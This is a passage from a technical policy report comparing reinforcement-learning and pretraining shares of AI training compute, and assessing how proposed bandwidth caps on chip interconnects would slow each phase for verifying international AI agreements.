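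Developers also differ in what they count. *Thomson* follows the European Union's method for reporting training compute, which multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilisation. It counts the 32 GPUs that ran judge models during each RL stage as a separate block. A developer who left the judges out would report a smaller RL share. Leaving them out would change the share more in chip-hours than in operations if they were mostly idle, like the ones Gao and colleagues measured.

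### Figures from before 2026

The early figures are mainly useful as history. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. These growth rates don't show how RL compute compared with pretraining compute in either company's models.

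In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described laboratories' spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. OpenAI may already have been an exception. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training, the stages after pretraining. If so, its spending on RL grew while the pretraining compute behind each model stayed the same.

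### Figures from 2026

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that post-training used around 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen models, and likely under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They thought Google had raised the share for Gemini 3, but that it was still small compared with other laboratories. These are outside estimates, and both companies have since released newer models.

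The highest figures are for Cursor's models. Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, the open model it started from. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold for the earlier Composer 1.5 and used more compute on post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model. This is weaker evidence than Cursor's own statement because it comes from a marketing blog post.

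The 85% is an upper limit on the RL share, because the additional training includes continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict more text and its copies exchange dense gradients. Even if half of the added compute went to continued pretraining, RL would account for about 42% of the total.

Cursor is also an unusual case because it started from another company's model, did none of the original pretraining, and trained the model mainly for coding. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Pretraining will probably take a larger share of that model's compute than of Composer 2.5's.

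*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use, has the clearest measurement of a complete pipeline. It reports that RL used about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total, not counting synthetic data that the developers generated in advance. The total was therefore about 8.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million to $25 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so the study covers a much smaller effort than a frontier laboratory's.

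Reflection's Beam run suggests a higher share. Running its RL system on all of its roughly 10,500 GPUs for four weeks would use about as many GPU-hours as the company's 6,144-GPU pretraining cluster uses in 48 days. This is an upper estimate because the system only grew to that size during the run.

The table converts the published figures to a common measure, RL or post-training as a share of the whole run.

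| Model or pipeline | Published figure | Share of the whole run | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining | 3.6% | Developer's figure, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% of pretraining | Under 5% | Outside estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen, early 2026 | About 5% of pretraining | About 5% | Outside estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
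| Composer 1.5 | More than the base model's pretraining | Over 50% | Second-hand report by Digital Applied |
| Composer 2.5 | 85%, including continued pretraining | Under 85% | Developer's figure, from Cursor |
| Pipeline in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | 17% of GPU-hours | 17% | Developer's measurement |

### What Anthropic's numbers imply

Anthropic has published more about its compute than most rivals, but its categories don't match the split between pretraining and RL. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories regularly report how they allocate their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, during one week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute and AI-driven research about 12%. Either category could include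 pretraining experiments, RL or synthetic data.

Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes RL. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov says "most" probably leaves out the largest models, Mythos and Fable.

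A ceiling on operations still allows very different splits of chips between training phases, because the number of chips needed depends on utilisation. At 23% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations would keep about 50,000 H100s busy for 100 days. At the reference fleet's 3.2% utilisation, the same number of operations would need about 370,000 H100s in the same time. A developer could therefore use most of its chips for RL and still report a total number of operations that looks modest.

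### Research outside the final run

These shares are for single models, which use only a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including RL, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, unreleased models, and synthetic data.

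The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took research spending from the companies' filings before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. They estimated the cost of each released model from its published size and training data. They matched each spending period to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for research some months before a model comes out.

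The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because a large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to the other two. All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

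Denain and Wu don't give a separate share for synthetic data, but a rough calculation for Trinity Large shows how much it could vary. About 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in its data mix were synthetic. Training on a token takes roughly six operations per active parameter, compared with two for generating one. If a model as large as Trinity Large had written the synthetic text, generation would have added 13% to the operations needed to pretrain on the whole mix. It would have added 31% to the chip-hours if generation ran at 10% utilisation, or almost doubled them at 3.2%. Developers can rewrite web pages with much smaller models, so the actual compute was probably well below this.

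Some synthetic data is generated without using the developer's own compute. If MiniMax trained on Claude's responses, as Anthropic alleges, it didn't use its own chips to generate them. Denain and Wu suggest that companies learning from the frontier can skip much of the experimentation, which fits MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs. Z.ai's lower share doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

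### Ord's argument that RL is an inefficient teacher

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has made the best-known case that RL cannot keep growing as it did in 2024 and 2025. The theoretical part of his argument is in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which compares how much information a model gains per unit of compute from RL and from pretraining.

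In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token out of a large vocabulary takes about 16 bits. Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model can already guess most of what comes next as it improves.

In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, the model learns at most one bit from a whole rollout, and it learns the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds 90% of the time learns about 0.47 bits per rollout, because success is the expected result. Rollouts of 10,000 tokens therefore provide at most 0.0001 bits per token, and the million-token rollouts that long agentic tasks may need provide at most 0.000001. Ord concludes that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

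By the same arithmetic, the reference run's 3 billion tokens per learner step would make up 100,000 rollouts and provide at most 100,000 bits. Pretraining on 3 billion tokens would provide about 9 billion bits, or 90,000 times as much.

Ord treats these numbers as upper limits, because a model may not use all the information it receives. He also says a developer could get more from each rollout by scoring partial success. Learning whether an attempt at a useful task worked may be worth more than learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He thinks RL succeeds because it teaches a narrow set of skills very well, while pretraining gives a model its breadth.

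*Bits per sample*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, extends this argument by splitting the information per operation into two factors, the number of samples per operation and the information in each sample. It argues that RL does worse on both for most of training.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord supports the theory with benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models. He compares how much a model's score improves with more RL during training and with more reasoning when the model answers. He finds that it typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. Developers could increase RL compute this much only because they started from a low base.

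The effect of the low base is easy to see from R1-Zero's 3.75%. Suppose a developer keeps the same pretraining and increases RL tenfold in each new version:

| RL compared with pretraining | RL share of the run | Increase in total compute over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 3.6% | |
| 37.5% | 27% | 1.3 times |
| 375% | 79% | 3.5 times |
| 3,750% | 97% | 8.1 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to the total compute for a training run, but the third increases the total almost tenfold. Once RL is the largest part of the run, its share has to grow more slowly, however much RL improves the model.

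### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that extra reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve to some extent, but points out that RL can enable a model to do tasks it could not have solved before with any amount of reasoning. Its main objections are that public data on RL scaling are thin and that RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3.

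Ord's theory also doesn't directly predict RL's share of compute. If RL teaches little per operation, a developer might give it little compute, but one who needs the skills it teaches would have to give it a larger share to make up for the low efficiency. The theory also explains why RL needs so much compute more easily than why its returns should shrink. Returns shrink only if the information per token falls as training goes on, which does happen when a developer moves to longer tasks.

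Anthropic's data somewhat support the view that RL is worth the compute it uses. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons mix different test settings, but the gaps are hard to explain by pretraining alone.

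### Where RL stops paying

Khatri and colleagues measured how returns fall within a single run. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models with RL and found that the pass rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here, C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 80% of the possible gain at four times C_mid, 91% at ten times and 99% at a hundred times. The tenfold increase from ten to a hundred times C_mid adds only 8% of the possible gain.

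Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the pass rates up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the results well up to 45,000.

This ceiling applies only to one model, training method and set of tasks. Computing the model's last layer in a more precise number format raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models reached higher ceilings. Developers can also add harder tasks, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. So the curve doesn't set a limit on RL compute across the industry, but it implies that a developer who keeps spending on RL also has to keep improving the model, the method or the tasks.

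*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of fixed compute budgets between pretraining and RL. With small budgets, nearly all the compute was best spent on pretraining, because extra RL couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best RL share for a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32%. The trend supports a growing RL share, but the model was 50,000 times smaller than the reference run's, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models.

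### The return of larger pretraining runs

The RL share also depends on pretraining, which many people expected to stop growing. In late 2024, the newsletter Understanding AI reported on this view and quoted the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end". By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel were reporting that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained a lot from scaling up pretraining, and that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems.

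OpenAI has since published supporting data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining results of its models since GPT-3.5 and argues that most other techniques harness abilities that come from pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

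Loss can fall without bigger runs, because better data and algorithms also lower it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would still like to see OpenAI's results plotted against training compute, but he expects the large laboratories to keep investing in pretraining. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are continuing to pretrain existing models. He guesses that a pretraining run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would be 15 times the ceiling, including RL, for most of the company's 2026 models.

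If pretraining grows again, RL's share of training compute could fall even while RL itself keeps growing. If a developer used equal compute for both, then made pretraining ten times as large and RL three times as large, RL's share would drop from 50% to 23%.

The absolute cost of post-training is rising. Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that its resource needs are putting complete frontier post-training out of reach for more and more researchers, much as happened with pretraining at the start of 2023. Demand for RL tasks has also grown. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several laboratories, now works mostly on RL. This shows where human effort goes but doesn't measure compute.

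Policy could also raise the share. Pachocki proposes that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits on progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that loss does not depend on the RL stage. A laboratory that reached such a limit could therefore shift to improving its models with RL, and Radar Digital reports that Kaplan warns of this.

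## What caps on links have been proposed, and have they been tested on reinforcement learning?

Link caps rely on the large gap between pretraining traffic and the text a model exchanges with its users. If a regulator set a cap between the two, a developer could keep serving users but would need impractically long to pretrain a new model. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) calculated that pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving it. The regulator would only measure how much the chips send, so it wouldn't have to see the developer's weights, code or data.

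RL doesn't fit this division well, since most of its computing is inference. A cap's effect on RL would depend on which link it limits, and the caps proposed so far range from limits on a single chip's connections to limits on the links into and out of a whole site.

### Export rules and the links of a single chip

The best-known legal limit on link speed applied to chips sold to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced US controls on advanced computing chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule covered only chips that could transfer a total of at least 600 GB/s over their inputs and outputs, not counting connections to memory, so it did not cover fast chips with slower links.

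The threshold applied to connections between neighbouring chips, usually inside one machine or rack. It is a poor guide to links between sites, which carry far less data per chip. In data-parallel pretraining, the whole reference run would send 400 GB/s between its two sites, counting both directions, which is less than the threshold for a single chip.

The limit lasted about thirteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with thresholds for total processing performance, which measures a chip's computing speed, and performance density, which relates that speed to the chip's area. The strictest controls applied to data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92. The bureau said it needed the change to cover chips that had escaped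 the 2022 rule but were still useful for training advanced AI. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get similar performance. In reply to one comment, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the new thresholds don't include one.

Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argues that the chip export controls were written when inference was a small part of frontier development. The controls left the H20, an NVIDIA chip optimised for inference, mostly exempt. By February 2026, the strongest chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H200, which Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes as well suited to both training and inference and roughly six times as powerful as the H20. RL uses inference to improve models,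 so a link cap that treats inference as harmless has the same weakness as the original controls.

### From the Fixed Set to caps between pods

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "Fixed Set", in which manufacturers would build chips into small groups with fast connections within each group and no easy way to connect the groups. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea for chips already in use by putting the limit in the networking equipment. The operator would divide a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. A physical switch would give each pod either a normal connection of around 400 Gbit/s or a restricted one of 1 Mbit/s, and inspectors and security cameras would check the switch's position.

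They worked out the 1 Mbit/s limit from Llama 3.1 405B, running on pods of 128 H100s:

1. A pod would process its share of a training batch in about 6.2 seconds and then exchange an 812 GB gradient, which takes 131 GB/s in each direction.
2. A pod serving users could read about 40,000 tokens of prompts per second. At 17 bits each, that is 85 KB/s.
3. A developer trying to evade the cap might merge 100 times less often and compress each merge 100-fold. Training would then need only 13.1 MB/s.
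4. To make even that version about 100 times slower, the cap has to be around 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbit/s.

The limit is only about 1.5 times the traffic needed for serving. Loading the model under it would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours.

They also considered a developer who splits a very deep model's layers between pods instead of copying the whole model to each one. Under the cap, the pods could pass along intermediate results for only 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing those results 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens a second, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

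A 1 Mbit/s cap would be easy to defeat with hidden equipment. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 Mbit/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for low-communication training, and suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They present the numbers as illustrative. Their analysis focuses on pretraining, but they say future agreements may also have to cover inference or post-training.

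A related proposal limits the number of connected chips instead of the number of bytes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes encrypted connections that could show which chips form a cluster and, if regulators required it, restrict the cluster's size. In RL, this restriction would mainly affect the learner, since the rollout fleet is easy to divide.

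### A prototype on four GPUs

In July 2026, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a working prototype of an interconnect limit. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a limit on the 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link between two machines with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. A monitoring program on each machine recorded traffic every 15 seconds.

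They ran training jobs that a cap is supposed to catch and inference jobs that it is supposed to allow:

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model and a small mixture-of-experts model, synchronising at every step | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, merging every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | Up to 700 KB/s |
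| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest an alert when traffic stays above 1 MB/s or exceeds 2 GB in an hour. They say a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Among the permitted workloads, image generation came closest to the limit. Video generation needed less bandwidth than image generation because the GPUs spent longer computing between transfers.

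DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the limit. This is good evidence that a cap would catch a basic version of DiLoCo, but weaker evidence that it would catch a developer who is trying to hide, because later versions compress the transfer and spread it evenly. With Covenant-72B's compression, one merge of an 8-billion-parameter model would be about 0.22 GB and could cross a 1 MB/s link in under four minutes. For the reference run's trillion-parameter model, the compressed merge would be 27 GB and take about 7.5 hours, so the cap would still be a serious obstacle for large models.

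The prototype would also be easy to cheat. Its monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A developer could also send data between the 15-second samples, although the hourly total would eventually reveal it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, built a limiter at about the same time using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. It limits traffic for each tray, a drawer of hardware in a rack. A limiter on separate hardware is harder to tamper with than a program on the machine being inspected.

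### How much traffic serving users needs

Four old GPUs serve few users, so the prototype's 10 KB/s is not a good guide to a modern data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a separate estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They assumed that each GPU handles up to about 10,000 tokens a second and that each token takes two bytes:

10,000 tokens per second × 72 GPUs × 2 bytes = 1.4 MB/s

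Pretraining the same model with 10-second steps would need about 260 GB/s, counting both directions, or roughly 190,000 times as much. But 1.4 MB/s still exceeds their own suggested limit of 1 MB/s, and it is 11 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed for a larger group of chips. Inference has become much faster since 2024, and a cap that regulators didn't raise would eventually interfere with ordinary service.

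*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, recommends a much higher cap of 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) per rack, averaged over a minute. It bases this on estimates of what a rack of 72 GPUs needs. Text takes at most 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with the extra data that web software adds. A service whose users upload many images could need 30 to 60 MB/s.

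Dividing each limit by the number of GPUs behind it shows how far apart the proposals are:

| Proposal | Link that it limits | Limit each way | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Out of a pod of 128 GPUs | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Out of a machine with 2 GPUs | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | Out of a rack of 72 GPUs | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |

Lucid Computing's looser cap relies on two other obstacles. Each rack would have only enough memory to run models of the permitted size, so it couldn't hold a much larger model in training. A router would also send each request to a random rack, which makes it hard to pass data to a particular rack. Lucid Computing estimates that pretraining a model ten times the permitted size would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as without the restrictions. An AI research tool produced that estimate, and the company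 had not yet built the system or tested attacks on it. In the same analysis, the multiple drops to as low as 25 if the operator can choose which racks share a router.

### What the tests leave out

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the difference in traffic between training and inference holds mainly for pretraining that updates all of a model's weights. They left RL and LoRA for future work, including whether RL could get around a cap and still make models significantly more capable, so their prototype provides no direct evidence about RL. Scher and Thiergart calculated their limits for pretraining, and Lucid Computing excludes RL within a single rack from the threats its design addresses.

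A cap's effect on RL would depend first on whether it limits the links between the learner's own chips. With four rollout chips for every learner chip, the reference run's learner would have 2,500 chips, or about 20 of Scher and Thiergart's pods. Those pods would have to exchange gradients at every step, so a cap between pods would obstruct the learner much as it obstructs pretraining. A cap that applied only between sites would not affect gradient exchange within a learner housed at one site.

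The rollout fleet is harder to restrict with a cap at any level. Its outgoing text looks much like the text a model writes for users, and a monitor that measures only volume can't tell them apart. The fleet needs regular weight updates, but operators serving users also need to load models. Scher and Thiergart's fast connection every 48 hours could carry a new version of the weights each time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either exceptions for infrequent bursts, which would have the same problem, or a trusted server that checks weights before they enter the cluster. The server is more promising for RL because a model that changes every few minutes would stand out.

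Lucid Computing says its design would still prevent RL from spreading efficiently across racks. That is plausible for the learner but doubtful for the fleet, because the reference run's 20 GB delta could cross a 1 Gbit/s link in under three minutes. The random router would be less effective against RL than against pretraining, because it penalises data that only one rack can use, and every rack in the fleet needs the same delta.

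Some developers already limit traffic at the edge of a whole site for security. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic limits outgoing data, which makes it slow to steal a model's weights. In RL across two sites, such limits would affect the learner's site, which has to send out weights, more than the fleet's site, which sends text.

Verifiers could inspect the traffic instead of limiting its volume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, devices that intercept the data moving between chips so that a verifier can check it against the work the developer declared. In principle, a tap could distinguish a weight update from a user's prompt, but it would handle far more sensitive information than a bandwidth limiter. Baker and colleagues say the technology still faces technical, logistical and security problems.

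Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap at one level of a data centre's network can miss traffic that stays at lower levels. Similarly, a cap between pods doesn't affect a learner that fits in one pod, and a cap between sites doesn't affect an RL run that keeps its learner and fleet on one campus.

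## How does the effect of a link cap change as these phases grow?

A link cap slows a phase of training when data takes longer to cross the link than the phase can afford to wait. The crossing time is the size of the data divided by the speed of the link. For the reference run's 20 GB delta and a cap of 100 Mbit/s:

20 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 Mbit/s = 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes

The table applies this arithmetic to the main flows under four caps. The tightest is the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggested for the link out of a single machine.

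| Flow and size | When the receiver needs it | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense gradient, 2 TB | Every 10 seconds | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 23 days |
| Full 8-bit checkpoint, 1 TB | Every 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 12 days |
| Delta, 20 GB | Every 10 minutes | 16 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Small delta, 5 GB | Every 10 minutes | 4 seconds | 40 seconds | 7 minutes | 83 minutes |
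| One step's rollout text, 24 GB | Every 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 3.2 minutes | 32 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| The same text with uncompressed router replay, 2.9 TB | Every 10 minutes | 39 minutes | 6.5 hours | 2.7 days | 34 days |
| A trillion tokens of synthetic data, 4 TB | Before the next training run | 53 minutes | 9 hours | 3.7 days | 46 days |

A 10 Gbit/s cap between the sites would make data-parallel pretraining 160 times slower, because each 10-second step would wait 27 minutes for its gradient. RL would slow down very little if the developer sent deltas and plain text. Router-replay records would take four times as long to send as the step that produced them, so the developer couldn't send them in full.

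At 100 Mbit/s, text becomes a problem too. The fleet writes 24 GB every 10 minutes, which takes 32 minutes to send. Packing each token and its log-probability into 4 bytes halves that to 16 minutes, but RL would still take about 1.6 times as long if the learner trained on every rollout. Synthetic data would still get through, since no other step has to wait for it.

If the 1 MB/s limit applies to each machine or rack, the fleet's text no longer shares one link. A rack of 72 chips writes 36,000 tokens a second, or 0.29 MB/s at 8 bytes per token, which fits under the cap. But every rack needs the whole weight delta, which takes 5.6 hours to arrive, or 83 minutes if it is as small as the "handful of gigabytes" in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

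### From transfer time to staleness

In asynchronous RL, these delays make the fleet's weights older. The table below uses the earlier staleness formula, with 10-minute learner steps and 10-minute rollouts. If a delta can't arrive before the next one is due, the learner has to publish less often, so each delta covers several steps. Going by Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements, a delta covering up to eight steps would be at most about 40 GB, and one covering 32 steps at most about 60 GB.

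| Cap | What the learner sends | Transfer time | Staleness in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 20 GB delta, every step | 2.7 minutes | 1 to 2 |
| 1 Gbit/s | Full 8-bit checkpoint, every 14th step | 2.2 hours | 14 to 28 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 40 GB delta, every sixth step | 53 minutes | 6 to 12 |
| 1 MB/s | 60 GB delta, as seldom as necessary | 17 hours | over 100 |

The 1 Gbit/s cap is harmless if sites send weight updates as deltas, but otherwise it is a serious problem. At 100 Mbit/s, rollouts become stale enough that experiments on small models disagree about the harm. The real lag might be smaller, because slow text transfer would also stretch each learner step to about 16 minutes, so the same delay would span fewer steps. At 1 MB/s, training would depend on methods that correct for very old rollouts, which researchers have tested only on much smaller models.

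A link cap adds fewer steps of staleness when each RL step takes longer. *NeMo-DCR* cites a measurement from Kimi K2's training in which generating one batch of rollouts took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of an RL step, so the whole step took about 3.9 hours. A delta that takes 5.6 hours to send would add only about a step and a half of staleness to a run like that, compared with 34 steps in the reference run. Published step times range from a few minutes to several hours, so the same cap could badly damage one RL run and hardly affect another.

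If the fleet does wait for new weights, the transfer lengthens each step. *NeMo-DCR* reports that sending a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions took 87.5 minutes, while sending a delta took 150 to 300 seconds. With Kimi K2's step time, waiting for the full checkpoint would make each step about 37% longer, and waiting for the delta would make it 1% to 2% longer. NVIDIA's engineers calculate that deltas would make such a step 1.4 to 1.5 times faster than full checkpoints, depending on how long the rollouts take.

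Those transfer times were measured with a synthetic model, made by doubling the layers of a 550-billion-parameter model. The engineers chose at random which weights changed, and set the share at 3% or 5%. They measured a share of roughly 1% to 2% in real training, so real deltas should arrive sooner.

### A simple model of the overall slowdown

A training run consists of phases that a cap affects to different degrees, so its overall slowdown is a weighted average:

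overall slowdown = (1 − s) × k + s × r

Here, s is the share of the run's chip-hours that would go to RL and synthetic data without a cap. Under the cap, pretraining takes k times as long, and RL and synthetic data take r times as long.

In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a pod takes about 6 seconds to process its share of a batch, so a 60-second gradient exchange makes training roughly ten times slower, which gives a k of about 10. An r of 1.1 is reasonable if the developer sends deltas. It allows for more waiting than the 1% to 2% in the *NeMo-DCR* calculation and matches the earlier target of keeping chips busy 90% of the time.

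With those two values, a run that spends a tenth of its chip-hours on RL and synthetic data slows down as follows:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 9.1

| Share of RL and synthetic data (s) | Overall slowdown at k = 10 | At k = 100 | k needed for an overall slowdown of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 90 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 51 | 19 |
| 0.85 | 2.4 | 16 | 60 |

A 100-day run would take two and a half years at the smallest share, 18 months at the middle one and 8 months at the largest. The largest share, 0.85, is the upper limit for Cursor's Composer 2.5, and most published figures are much lower.

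Sarbakysh and Moskvin list the possibility of training for longer as a weakness of link caps, but they don't consider it a major concern because reasonable limits would slow training about 100-fold. That slowdown applies to a run that is nearly all pretraining. If RL and synthetic data took 85% of the chip-hours, a cap that slowed only the pretraining 100-fold would slow the whole run about 16-fold, and one that slowed the pretraining tenfold would add a few months.

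In this model, raising k by 1 raises the overall slowdown by 1 − s, while raising r by 1 raises it by s. At a share of 0.85, slowing RL therefore has almost six times the effect of slowing pretraining by the same amount. A regulator who designed a rule around gradients would be targeting the phase with less effect on the overall slowdown.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest simplification is that pretraining has to cross the capped link. A developer with two equal sites can pretrain at one of them, which takes twice as long as using both but sends no gradients between sites. That puts a ceiling of 2 on k, however tight the cap is. With half the run in RL and synthetic data, the overall slowdown is then:

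0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.55

Even this overstates the loss, because the other site can generate synthetic data or run experiments in the meantime. In general, k can't exceed the number of equal groups of chips that the cap separates. That limit is 2 for two large campuses but about 139 for 10,000 chips divided into racks of 72, so a cap on links between racks can have a far larger effect than a cap on links between sites.

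Low-communication training also lowers k. If transfers fully overlap with computing, k is the average rate the method needs divided by the cap, with a minimum of 1. The last row of this table applies the same rule to RL.

| Method | Average rate needed | Slowdown at 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.6 Tbit/s | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Merge every 100 steps, 16-bit | 16 Gbit/s | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
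| Merge every 100 steps, 4-bit | 4 Gbit/s | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Merge every 30 steps, Covenant-72B compression | 0.7 Gbit/s | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| RL with tightly packed text | 0.16 Gbit/s | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The gap between pretraining and RL is a factor of 10,000 with data parallelism and only about 4.5 with the heaviest compression. These figures don't account for any loss of model quality, and no one has tried the compressed methods at this scale, so the true values of k are probably higher.

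Developers also have reasons to adopt these methods without a cap, such as reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates a run on 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year. A conventional run that can drop failed hardware and continue spends 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 80% for eight groups that train independently and merge occasionally. If the largest developers switch for reliability, k will already be low when a cap takes effect.

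The calculation also assumes that s stays fixed. If a cap made pretraining ten times slower and RL only 1.1 times slower, a developer would shift chips towards RL. Cutting pretraining from half of the chip-hours to a quarter and giving the rest to RL would reduce the overall slowdown from 5.6 times to 3.3 times, but the resulting model would be different and probably worse.

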